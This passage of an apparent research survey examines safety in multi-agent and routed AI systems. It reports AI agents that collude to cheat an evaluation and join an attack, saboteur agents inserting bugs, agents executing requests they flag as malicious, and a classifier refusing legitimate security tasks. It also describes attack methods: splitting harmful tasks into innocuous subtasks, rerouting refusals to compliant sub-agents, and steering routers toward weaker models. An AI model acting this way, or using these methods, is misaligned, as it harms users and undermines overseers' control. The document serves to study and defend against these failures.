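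The factors measure how much extra work arises from coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text of the agents' runs. The factors can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent failed on 53% of tasks, and even a system that failed every time would have less than twice that failure rate. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of task failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. The table shows both measures, with the failure ratios calculated from the average success rates.

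| Structure | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Extra-work factor | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined without comparison | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Peers that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator, with some debate between sub-agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

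Central coordination did better than leaving the agents unconnected, but on average it only matched a single agent and took almost four times as many turns. A higher extra-work factor does not always go with more failures. The debating peers have a higher factor than the orchestrated system but fail slightly less often. In the researchers' statistical model, the factor did not significantly predict success by itself after they accounted for the other measurements.

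The averages also hide large differences between tasks. An orchestrator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 35% to 63%, because sub-agents could look into filings, news and operations separately. It lowered the rate from 57% to 28% on a planning game in which each step depends on the last.

The breakdown by type is more useful for tracing errors. Agents working alone left out necessary context in 16% to 25% of cases, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8%. Numerical errors fell much less, from between 21% and 24% to 18%. One plausible reason is that an orchestrator can see when a report lacks something it asked for, but can't tell that a figure is wrong unless someone checks the source.

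### When the stronger model does more damage

Research on faulty agents began with single-tier systems. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues (2024) altered some agents in each team so that they made errors. One method used GPT-3.5 to rewrite an agent's role description into a malicious version. They found that chains were the most fragile structure and hierarchies were more resilient. McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, point out that nothing in those chains could correct a mistake. A quality-assurance agent wrote a report at the end, but no agent acted on it, so the engineer's code was always the final output.

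McAllister and colleagues rebuilt the chain to test whether its structure or its lack of correction caused the problem, and whether larger models would help. Agents acting as product manager, architect and project manager prepared the work, and an engineer agent wrote the code for 164 short Python problems. In the sabotage condition, the engineer was instructed to insert subtle bugs, such as a reversed comparison, without breaking the syntax, and the other agents were not told. The researchers then repeated the test with a reviewer that could send its findings to a "fixer", which produced the final code. They used ten open-weight models from two families, with the same model in every role. These are the results for the larger models, as the percentage of problems solved.

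| Model | Normal engineer | Saboteur | Normal engineer, with fixer | Saboteur, with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 84.1 | 56.7 | 83.5 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 84.1 | 60.4 | 83.5 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 84.1 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 91.5 | 70.7 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 97.6 | 43.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

Without a fixer, the chain built on the strongest of these six models performed worst under sabotage. With a saboteur present, a chain built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen solved 82% of the problems, while one built on the 27-billion-parameter version solved 44%. The smaller model apparently followed the malicious instruction too poorly to do much harm. The trend isn't perfectly consistent, since sabotage lowered the score slightly less for the largest Gemma than for the middle one.

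This is an exception to the idea that the weakest component determines how dangerous a system is, but it involves a different failure from the forged records. Wang and Mannby's readers were deceived and needed skill to notice it, while skill helped the saboteur carry out a task it already knew. Replacing a component with a stronger model can therefore make a system harder to fool, but also more harmful if someone gains control of that component's instructions.

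The recovery with a fixer is impressive, but the task favoured it. The problems are short enough for a capable model to solve from scratch, so a fixer may have written a correct answer without understanding the sabotage. Each agent in the original chain could also see all earlier output, which is similar to the direct access to evidence that protected Wang and Mannby's aggregators. Fixing a subtle bug in a large codebase is harder, as McAllister and colleagues acknowledge. None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant, but a few points are hard to detect with 164 problems, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma still lost eight of them.

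The fixer was always as capable as the saboteur, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one is stronger than the other, which is what a builder of a mixed system would most want to know. If a large model writes the code and a smaller one checks it, the saboteur has the advantage. With the roles reversed, the fixer should do at least as well as it did here, provided it reads the code and not just a report on it.

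### A weak orchestrator above strong sub-agents

Putting the cheap model in charge looks like a mistake, because the orchestrator writes every brief and decides which reports to believe, and the cheap models in *The Harness Effect* were poor at delegating. In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues tested both a strong model directing cheap ones and the reverse on a web-research benchmark of 100 questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly. The figures for all-strong teams are derived from the differences they report.

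| Models (strong, weak) | Strong in both roles | Strong orchestrator, weak sub-agents | Weak orchestrator, strong sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-nano | 34 | 19 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43 | 37 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37 | 18 | 23 |

The weak orchestrator did better in all three families, but by two to five points on 100 questions, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues take the result as a sign that the sub-agents' capability matters more than the orchestrator's. That is plausible for web research, where most of the difficulty is in finding and reading the pages.

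The paper also claims that the Claude team with a weak orchestrator beat the all-strong team by 31%. That comparison uses a score of 32% for the all-strong team, from one of the paper's figures. The table of mixed teams implies a score of 43%, which would mean the team with the weak orchestrator did very slightly worse. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the claim is not a reason to use a weak model as the orchestrator.

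Weak sub-agents may not be the main reason the mixed teams did badly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5, both strong models, the score was 17%, lower than with any of the weak sub-agents. Some problem in the hand-off between unfamiliar models may have lowered scores more than the difference in capability did. Mixed teams whose members debated and voted as peers did not have this problem, and on average scored two points above the all-strong teams.

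The results above measure accuracy. The closest thing to a safety test is an experiment by Triedman and colleagues that mixed GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in Crew AI, with one model directing another. Four attacks used either a local file or a web page to try to make the system run malicious code or send out private data. On average, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time with GPT-4o in both roles, 46% with GPT-4o directing GPT-4o-mini, 34% with GPT-4o-mini in both roles, and 22% with GPT-4o-mini directing GPT-4o.

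The system with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents was the hardest to attack. Triedman and colleagues suggest that a more advanced orchestrator carries out multi-step attacks more reliably, much as the larger saboteurs followed their instructions more closely. That doesn't explain why, under a weak orchestrator, the attack succeeded less often when GPT-4o replaced the mini sub-agents. GPT-4o may have passed on less of the planted text, or the two models may have worked together badly. A system that resists an attack because it can't complete a sequence of steps will also fail at some legitimate tasks.

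Neither experiment tests the most obvious danger of a weak orchestrator, which is that it may drop correct warnings from stronger models. If Haiku directed several copies of Opus in the contract search, the copies would probably report a suspicious clause, but Haiku would have to treat the warning as important and keep it in the final answer. Haiku might also assign them the wrong clause to check. A test would need to count the correct warnings the orchestrator drops as well as the false reports it accepts.

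### Training that teaches models to defer

Developers increasingly train models to work with other agents, which may make the models too willing to go along with what those agents say or do. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its own report, OpenAI links the improvised communication to training with a collaboration tool that lets a model start sub-agents and exchange information with them.

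An agent defers to another, rather than just communicating with it, when it gives up its own task or judgement because the other agent has asked it to or has already acted. According to Anderson (2026) in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI believes that training models to serve as sub-agents played an important part in making them defer to one another. A plausible explanation is that if training rewards a sub-agent when the whole team succeeds, accepting the orchestrator's plan usually earns more reward than questioning it. The habit could then carry over to messages from agents that have no authority over the sub-agent.

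The published evidence for this is still limited. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model involved and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. This fits the idea that training made the behaviour worse, but it doesn't separate the effect of sub-agent training from that of everything else the model was learning. Anderson also cautions that agents may have been easier to influence because they were already looking for ways to cheat and their peers' behaviour gave them a justification.

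A more direct test would give a model the same false message before and after its sub-agent training, once as an orchestrator's instruction, once as a sub-agent's report and once as a peer's comment. Wang and Mannby's results suggest that the model's response would depend on the form of the message. In their simulated comparison, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never gave up a correct answer just because a peer contradicted it.

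## How splitting a task changes what models refuse

When a user deliberately asks for something harmful, the main safeguard is refusal. Developers usually test refusal by giving a model the whole request and counting how often it declines. This test is a poor guide to how a system will behave if most of its models never see the whole request.

A system refuses a request when one of its components declines and the run therefore ends without pursuing the harmful goal. For that to happen, some component has to see enough to recognise the harm, and its refusal has to stop the run. Suppose an employee asks the contract assistant to pose as a supplier's bank and write to the supplier asking for account details. A model that reads this request will probably decline, but a sub-agent that only has to find the name of the supplier's accounts manager has no reason to. The orchestrator might note in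 its plan that the request looks like fraud, but the note doesn't stop the run if the software sends out the subtasks anyway.

### One model in thirteen configurations

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests multi-agent systems on three sets of harmful tasks written for single agents. BrowserART has 100 tasks in a web browser, such as phishing and fraud, OS-Harm has 44 on a desktop computer, and RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code. The user makes each request openly, and nobody plants text or tampers with an agent. The systems have 13 configurations, which differ in how they divide the roles, which agents can talk to each other, and what parts of the others' work each agent can see. None of the prompts contain safety instructions, so every refusal comes from the models' training.

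The researchers sorted each run into one of four outcomes:

- *planning refusal*, where the system declines before any work starts;
- *execution refusal*, where an agent declines after receiving its part;
- *harmful action*, where the system takes at least one harmful step but doesn't reach the goal;
- *harmful task*, where it reaches the goal.

They ran six models on BrowserART, three on OS-Harm and two on RedCode-Gen. The table shows three of the BrowserART configurations. In the second, a planner writes out the full list of actions and a single executor performs them without reporting back between actions. In the third, an orchestrator directs two specialists, one that clicks and fills in forms and one that scrolls and opens pages. The first number is the number of harmful tasks completed out of 100, and the number in brackets also includes runs that took a harmful step without reaching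 the goal.

| Model | One agent | Planner and one executor | Orchestrator and two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 (24) | 5 (7) | 38 (58) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 (3) | 3 (28) | 1 (2) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 (4) | 5 (22) | 3 (11) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 (7) | 0 (1) | 7 (13) |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 (17) | 23 (45) | 40 (70) |
| Llama 70B | 27 (43) | 34 (42) | 42 (56) |

With two specialists, GPT-4o completed almost four times as many harmful tasks as it did alone. It also did slightly better on harmless tasks (95% compared with 93%), so the riskier design would have looked like an improvement in an ordinary performance test.

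Hagag and colleagues describe the better-aligned models as largely resistant, and GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the BrowserART tasks. But with a planner and one executor, it took at least one harmful step in 28 runs (the number in brackets), compared with 3 when it worked alone. If the harmful step is sending a message or deleting a file, it hardly matters that the system didn't finish the task. On OS-Harm, GPT-5.4 completed as many as 7 of the 44 tasks, though it completed 5 by itself. On RedCode-Gen, it completed at most 2 of 160 in any configuration.

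### Where the refusals went

Working alone, GPT-4o refused 75 of the 100 BrowserART tasks at the planning stage and completed 10 of the other 25. With two specialists, the orchestrator refused 40 tasks, the specialists refused 2, and the system completed 38 of the 60 that passed planning. The orchestrator let through 2.4 times as many tasks, and the system was about 1.6 times as likely to complete each one.

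The usual explanation is that splitting a task hides its purpose. Each specialist starts with an empty context and receives only the orchestrator's latest instruction. In one published run, GPT-4o refused to write a phishing email when working alone. As an orchestrator, it sent three instructions to fill in a field and one to press a button, none of which gave a specialist reason to refuse. This explanation accounts well for the two execution refusals.

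It does not explain why the orchestrator refused far less often than the single agent, since both received the user's full request. Part of the reason may be that the orchestrator is prompted to give either a thought, the name of a specialist and an instruction, or a signal that the job is finished, with no obvious way to decline. Delegating a harmless-looking step may also seem less like wrongdoing than taking the step oneself. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

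Another result suggests that missing context is not the whole problem. With four specialists on BrowserART, GPT-4o completed 33% of the harmful tasks when every agent could see the full history of actions and reasoning, compared with 31% when each agent's memory was private. Execution refusals stayed at 2%.

The wording of the subtasks may matter as much as their separation. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a model that always refused certain tasks when used alone but almost never refused them inside a multi-agent system. In a related test, the researchers combined all of an orchestrator's subtasks into one list and gave it to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the published example, Sonnet could see every step and still ran a malicious script. The researchers also found that when Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Opus refuse, they nearly always do so at the first step. If the first instruction looks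 routine, later steps may get little scrutiny.

Specialists do refuse when their part of a task reveals its purpose. On RedCode-Gen with two specialists, the GPT-4o orchestrator refused only 14% of the requests, but the specialists refused another 36%. Writing a function requires knowing what it should do, while filling in a field doesn't.

### No layout was safest everywhere

Hagag and colleagues also varied how four specialist agents were connected. In a star, an orchestrator assigns all the work. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next in a fixed order. In a mesh, any agent can hand work to any other. These are the percentages of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

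| Layout | BrowserART | RedCode-Gen | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The star was the riskiest of the three layouts in the browser and the safest for code. Its lead over the mesh on RedCode-Gen could easily be chance (28 tasks against 33, out of 160), and the whole OS-Harm column is based on between 2 and 7 completed tasks. But the star's poor result in the browser and the chain's poor result on code are too large to dismiss.

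Agents in the mesh could see the overall goal, and their planning refusal rate was 78%, compared with 45% in the star. The code chain, which ran from design to coding, review and testing, refused only 8% of requests at the planning stage. Hagag and colleagues suspect that after the design step, a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification. They say they had expected the effects to be in the same direction across environments and have no theory of why they weren't. They didn't test monitors or policy checks, which could change the ranking again.

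### What follows for mixed systems

Hagag and colleagues used the same base model for every role in each configuration, then repeated the test with another model, so the rise from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL was measured with Qwen directing Qwen. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), the delegating agent and its subordinate also normally share a model, so that any change in safety comes from the structure and not from a difference in ability. Each team in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) also runs on one model. This is a sensible control, but it leaves open what happens when a safer model directs a less safe one, or the reverse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, warns that the same architecture can raise risk with some models and lower it with others.

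In *Delegated Misalignment*, Claude working alone refused 59% of 49 hazardous tasks, while the GPT model at least partly complied with 76%.

With four specialists on BrowserART, the GPT-5.4 orchestrator refused 93 of the 100 tasks at the planning stage, and the Qwen3-VL orchestrator refused 24. If refusal depends mainly on the orchestrator's own model, then as a rough guess, a GPT-5.4 orchestrator with Qwen specialists would let through about 7 harmful tasks, and a Qwen orchestrator with GPT-5.4 specialists about 76. The experiment doesn't show whether the GPT-5.4 specialists would stop many of those 76, because so few tasks reached them.

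On this reasoning, a strong orchestrator should protect better against a malicious user than it did against the forged records in Wang and Mannby's tests. The orchestrator is the first to receive the user's request and receives all of it, whereas only the reader received the forged records. This is still a guess that needs testing, since GPT-5.4's planning refusals fell from 93 to 61 when it wrote a full plan for one executor.

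### Refusals that do not stop the run

Recognising the harm is not enough if the run continues. Arora and colleagues, whose two examples of ignored warnings appeared in the discussion of weak links, built a labelling scheme called DHARMA to count such cases. It gives each run one label:

- *planner-stop*: the planner refuses and the run ends;
- *planner-ignored*: the planner refuses or warns, but the run continues;
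- *planner-failed*: the planner neither refuses nor produces a valid plan, and the run continues;
- *sub-agent-stop*: a sub-agent refuses and the run ends;
- *sub-agent-ignored*: a sub-agent refuses, but the harmful task goes ahead;
- *unmitigated execution*: nobody refuses.

A language model assigns the labels. In slides for a 2026 talk, Arora and colleagues report that it agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

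The table shows results for GPT-4o in every role, as percentages of runs. AgentHarm contains openly harmful requests, SafeArena has harmful tasks on copies of real websites, and RedCode tests whether agents will run dangerous code. A dash marks a label with no reported value. The remaining runs were errors or failed plans.

| Benchmark and framework | Planner-stop | Planner-ignored | Sub-agent-stop | Sub-agent-ignored | Nobody refused |
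|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, Magentic | 3.5 | 0.8 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| AgentHarm, LangGraph | 78.7 | – | 4.7 | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| SafeArena, Magentic | 3.1 | 0.0 | 30.5 | – | 66.4 |
| SafeArena, LangGraph | 52.4 | – | 15.6 | 0.4 | 30.4 |
| RedCode, Magentic | 3.3 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 79.4 |
| RedCode, LangGraph | 4.3 | – | 13.6 | 1.4 | 80.7 |

Ignored refusals are rare as a share of all runs, and failures in which no agent refuses are far more common. But few sub-agents refused on RedCode, and when one did under Magentic, the harmful task went ahead about a third of the time. Some of those refusals came only after an earlier step had done the damage, which also counts as an ignored refusal.

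The frameworks refuse at different stages. On AgentHarm, LangGraph's planner stopped most runs. When Magentic's planner declined to write a plan, the software had no instruction to halt, so it still called the sub-agents. Refusal then depended on the sub-agents, which usually did refuse, so the results make Magentic's design look safer than it is.

In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems*, a talk about this work, Joel (2026) describes orchestrators that treat a refusal as a routing error and look for another sub-agent that will comply. He recommends that any sub-agent's refusal stop the whole system, and that orchestrators pass on the purpose of a task along with the instruction. In a single-tier system, the second sub-agent the orchestrator tries is the same model with a different prompt, but in a mixed system it could be a cheaper model with weaker refusal training. The task could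 then end up with the model least likely to refuse it. Arora and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

In their results, splitting a task does not always weaken refusal. A single GPT-4o agent completed 57% of the AgentHarm tasks, compared with 29% for Magentic and 19% for LangGraph. Both frameworks also completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent on SafeArena. Magentic was less safe than the single agent on RedCode (84% against 63%) and on ASB, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks (93% against 82%), while LangGraph was safer than the single agent on both. A separate planning step seems to give the model another chance to refuse. On BrowserART, for example, GPT-4o's planning refusals rose from 75% to 90% when a planner wrote instructions for one executor. But the same change lowered its planning refusals on RedCode-Gen from 84% to 48%.

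Where refusals happen also depends on the model. When Arora and colleagues ran the smaller Qwen3-30B in every role on AgentHarm, its planner under Magentic never stopped a run, while its sub-agents stopped 82%. Only 16% of runs had no refusals, fewer than with GPT-4o, but on RedCode 99% had none. Swapping the planner's model could therefore remove a layer of refusals that the original design depended on, even if the new model scores well when used in every role.

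A component can also fail to act on its own warning. In *TAMAS* (2025), an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then carried it out. Disagreement between sub-agents doesn't reliably prevent risky actions either. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight orchestrators that choose among sub-agents with different displayed identities. When one sub-agent contradicted another's risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72% of cases on average. A safer response was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. An attacker can fake the displayed identities, so the test measures misplaced trust in labels as well as how orchestrators handle disagreement.

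### When delegation blocks legitimate work

Splitting a task can also make a system refuse too much. In August 2026, the company Quesma published a test of four Claude models in Claude Code. Fable 5 planned and delegated, Opus 5 did the work, Sonnet 5 checked it, and Haiku 4.5 gathered information. The system attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark five times.

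Three legitimate security tasks failed on all five attempts: finding a leaked secret, blocking malicious scripts in a web page, and recovering a password. Opus 5 never started on them; instead, Claude Code returned a message that it could not respond with that model. Without an orchestrator, Opus 5 solved the same tasks in all six runs.

The author attributes the block to a safety classifier, a separate check on the text going to the model, and suspects that a bare instruction to find a secret looks more suspicious than the full task. If so, leaving out the task's innocent purpose triggered the block, whereas in the phishing example leaving out the harmful purpose led the specialists to comply. The author could not confirm this explanation. Using Opus 4.8 as the executor gave the same result, so greater caution in the newer model was not the cause.

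This system did mix different models, but the test doesn't show that mixing them caused the block. It compared Opus 5 under Fable 5 with Opus 5 alone, and Opus 5 delegating to another copy of itself might have triggered the same block. The result does complicate Joel's advice, because a system that stops at every refusal will also stop at mistaken ones. A person who can see the original request could tell mistaken refusals from justified ones.

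In the same test, review was optional, and the orchestrator called the checker in 76% of runs. The system solved the task in 91% of reviewed runs and 43% of unreviewed ones, which the author takes as a reason to make review compulsory. Much of that gap may be a selection effect, as the author partly concedes, because the orchestrator called the checker only when it treated the work as finished. The refused runs probably had nothing to review. If all 15 were in the unreviewed group, removing them would raise its success rate from 43% to about 50%.

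Hand-offs show a similar pattern. Runs with three to five hand-offs succeeded 90% of the time, while those with six or more succeeded 50% of the time and cost nearly four times as much. Hard tasks probably need more attempts, so this doesn't prove that capping delegation would help. The whole system solved 78% of the tasks for $1,178, about twice the cost of the best single-model entry, which solved 83.8%. These figures all come from one benchmark run, reported on a company blog. The post puts the score at 80.5% if the three refused tasks are counted as solved, but three of 89 tasks would add 3.4 points, not 2.5.

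### Combining models for misuse

An attacker, as well as a system's builder, can choose which models to combine. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that someone can combine a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that doesn't, and get harmful results far more often than with either alone. The strong model is asked only for harmless output, so the attacker doesn't have to break its safeguards, which limits what better refusal training can do. The models tested are now old, but this remains one of the few experiments on refusal in which the models' capability levels really differed.

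Real attackers have used task splitting too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Its system divided the work among Claude sub-agents so that each part looked legitimate by itself. The operators also deceived Claude by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic describes Claude in every role and doesn't mention mixing stronger and weaker models, so the campaign is evidence about task splitting but not about such mixes.

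Anderson concludes that monitoring each agent separately can miss harm that only the group produces. Measurements of individual subtasks support this. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) divided 253 harmful tasks into an average of six subtasks each and showed every subtask to three safety classifiers without the rest of the task. The classifiers judged about 97% of the subtasks harmless. If the judgements were independent from one subtask to the next, a system that stopped at the first alarm would catch only about one such task in six. The researchers had designed the subtasks to look harmless, so ordinary delegation should leave more clues. A monitor that sees every subtask in a system would do better, but it would still miss any work the attacker sends to another company's model.

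## Deciding which model handles a request

A strong model acting as an orchestrator receives the user's whole request, even if weaker models do most of the work. With a router or a cascade, the strong model may never receive the request, and the safety training that applies is the answering model's.

### How the choice works

The simplest routers follow written rules, such as sending every legal question to the large model and every translation to the small one. Mane routes each step of his agents' work by whether he can write a check for it before it runs. Steps with a check go to the cheapest model that passes it, and steps where someone has to judge what counts as correct go to the large model. He found this worked better than routing by difficulty, though that is one engineer's experience.

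A trained router is a classifier that uses the text of a request to estimate how likely the large model is to give the better answer. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the router sends the request to the large model. RouteLLM, a 2024 research project, released four routers that researchers still use in tests. One compares the request with past questions, one uses matrix factorisation to score each model on the request, one is a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT, and one is an 8-billion-parameter language model that gives a rating from 1 to 5.

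Builders set the threshold to control costs, but a threshold that suits one kind of traffic can be badly wrong for another. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) used thresholds tuned on chat conversations to send about half of requests to the strong model. With those thresholds, about 98% of school maths and multiple-choice questions went to the strong model.

A cascade chooses after the small model has answered. FrugalGPT, an early example from 2023, tried models in order of price and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was good enough. The confidence score can also be the small model's own statement of how sure it is, or a measurement such as how often it gives the same answer when asked again. If c is the confidence score and t is the threshold, the rule is:

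accept the small model's answer if c ≥ t; otherwise, escalate to the large model

If the system accepts a share a of the small model's answers, its total error rate is

E = a × e₁ + (1 − a) × e₂

where e₁ is the small model's error rate on the answers the system accepts and e₂ is the large model's error rate on the escalated requests. The same formula works for a router if a is the share of requests it sends to the small model. Neither rate is the model's average over all requests. Escalated requests tend to be harder, so a builder can't simply insert published benchmark scores.

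### What average accuracy hides

Suppose the contract assistant receives 1,000 requests, and 20 of them are hazardous, such as the earlier request to pose as a supplier's bank. The router sends 12 of these to the large model and leaves 8 with the small one. The small model mishandles half of the hazardous requests it gets, and the large model mishandles 5%. The expected number of failures is

8 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.05 = 4.6

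If the large model handled every request, the expected number of dangerous failures would be 20 × 0.05, or 1.0, so the router makes them 4.6 times as common. But if the two models do equally well on the other 980 requests, the extra 3.6 failures lower average accuracy by only 0.36 percentage points. A builder who looked only at accuracy and cost would probably consider the router a success.

Improving the large model would hardly help, since even a perfect one would leave 4.0 expected failures. Sending the large model four more of the hazardous requests would reduce the total to 2.8. The builder has to count failures on hazardous requests separately to notice the problem.

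### Difficulty is not danger

Most routers learn from comparisons of answer quality, so they estimate how hard a request is. But many dangerous requests are easy. Writing a threatening letter, for example, takes little skill, so training on answer quality doesn't teach a router to send that request to the large model.

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how routing affects safety. They asked 50 harmful questions, each directly and in four jailbreak versions (rewordings meant to get past a model's refusals). The strong model, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the 250 prompts, and the weak one, Mixtral-8x7B, to 76%. They then used each of the four RouteLLM routers to choose between the two models, with the threshold set so that half of the prompts went to each model. The routed systems gave harmful answers to between 40.4% and 45.2% of the prompts.

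Tossing a coin to choose the model for each prompt would give about 43.2%, the average of the two models' rates. The routers therefore did almost nothing to keep the prompts that Mixtral mishandles away from it.

Thresholds tuned on ordinary questions might do worse. Zhang and colleagues set theirs to split the harmful prompts evenly between the two models, and they also published the thresholds that would evenly split other sets of questions. On all four routers, the threshold for the harmful prompts was lower than those for school maths and multiple-choice questions, which means the routers rated the typical harmful prompt as easier. A threshold tuned on either of those sets would send more than half of the harmful prompts to Mixtral, the weaker model. Both models are now old, and newer small models may refuse more often. That would narrow the gap between the tiers but wouldn't make the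 routers better at recognising harmful prompts.

### Overconfident small models

A cascade works only if the small model's confidence is usually low when its answer is wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example of how much this can vary between models of similar ability. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, so it declined to answer only about 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined about 52%.

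Suppose a cascade escalates a question only when the small model declines to answer, and the large model is gpt-5-thinking, which gets 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong. If the small model is o4-mini, which gets 75% wrong and declines 1%, the total error rate is 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 75%. If it is gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gets 26% wrong and declines 52%, the total is 0.26 + 0.52 × 0.40, or about 47%. The real rates would probably be higher, because the questions a small model declines are likely to be harder than average. o4-mini is still a much worse first stage than gpt-5-thinking-mini, despite its slightly higher accuracy score.

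Raising the threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. If they get the same scores, a higher threshold sends more requests to the large model without singling out the ones the small model got wrong.

### Pushing a request to the weaker model

A router reads text that the user controls, so a user can try to manipulate it. Shafran and colleagues found that adding a short string of nonsense to a request could change which model received it. Their main attack pushed requests to the strong model, which would raise the operator's costs or give the attacker better answers than they had paid for. In a smaller test of the reverse attack, they diverted between 9% and 80% of the strong model's requests to the weak model on three of the four RouteLLM routers, and no more than 5% on the fourth, which was built from a language model.

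Plain-language instructions were an unreliable way to influence the router's choice of model. When Shafran and colleagues added text telling the router to treat school maths questions as complex, the matrix factorisation router sent every question to the weak model, including those it would otherwise have sent to the strong one. These routers score the text without following its instructions, so defences designed for prompt injection may not work for them.

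Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of attack to their 250 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that received a harmful answer under the most effective attack on each router. The last column is an estimate from the error formula, using each model's average rate.

| Router | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers, attacked | Prompts sent to weak model, attacked | Estimate from formula |
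|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 45.2 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 50.7 |
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8 | 73.4 | 96.2 | 73.5 |
| Similarity to past questions | 45.2 | 58.9 | 72.6 | 58.0 |
| Language model | 40.4 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 54.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude, as Wang and Mannby do, that a system is only as safe as its weakest model. Without an attack, however, the system's failure rate fell between those of its two models. It came close to the weak model's rate only on the router where the attacker could divert almost every prompt.

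An attacker may be able to steer a router with a plain request instead of a nonsense string. OpenAI designed GPT-5's router to respond to explicit requests, such as a user asking it to think hard. Zhang and colleagues cite a news report of someone who got a harmful answer from GPT-5 by asking it to respond quickly, which sent the request to a faster and less secure model.

One proposed defence is a filter that looks for manipulated requests before they reach the router. In the reported tests, it detected more than 99% of known attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary requests on average. But the filter was trained on examples of similar attacks, so these figures are weak evidence that it would stop a new attack designed to avoid it. Builders can also run the same safety check on every answer, whichever model wrote it, so that an attacker gains less by diverting a request.

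### Can a router choose the safer model?

A router could instead learn to predict harmful responses. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested this on records of how 44 models had responded to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Their router estimated from the text of a request how likely each model was to respond harmfully, and could send the request to the model with the lowest estimate.

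The router's predictions were measured with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The router's AUROC was 0.86 when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, but 0.65 when whole categories were new to it.

Whether routing was worthwhile depended largely on that difference. On familiar categories, the router did better on average than any single model, even one picked with hindsight. On new categories, Bhatti and Vaddina compared it with a single model chosen using the training data, as a builder would have to do. With two models available, the router reduced harmful responses by an average of 0.7 percentage points, while a perfect choice for every request would have reduced them by about 8. The median improvement was zero because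 the router usually sent everything to one model. This weakens the case for routing as a safeguard, since attackers have good reason to try unfamiliar requests.

Using the safest model for every request also has a drawback, because the model with the lowest harm rate in the group refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

Cascades offered little more. Of the 96 that Bhatti and Vaddina tested, 16 produced less harm than the best option that could have been chosen in advance for the same planned budget, and the largest improvement was less than half a percentage point. Thirteen of the 16 also did the users' tasks as well. In twelve of those thirteen, the reduction in harm came from the cheap model, and escalation added almost nothing. In the thirteenth, escalation cut harm by 5.7 points.

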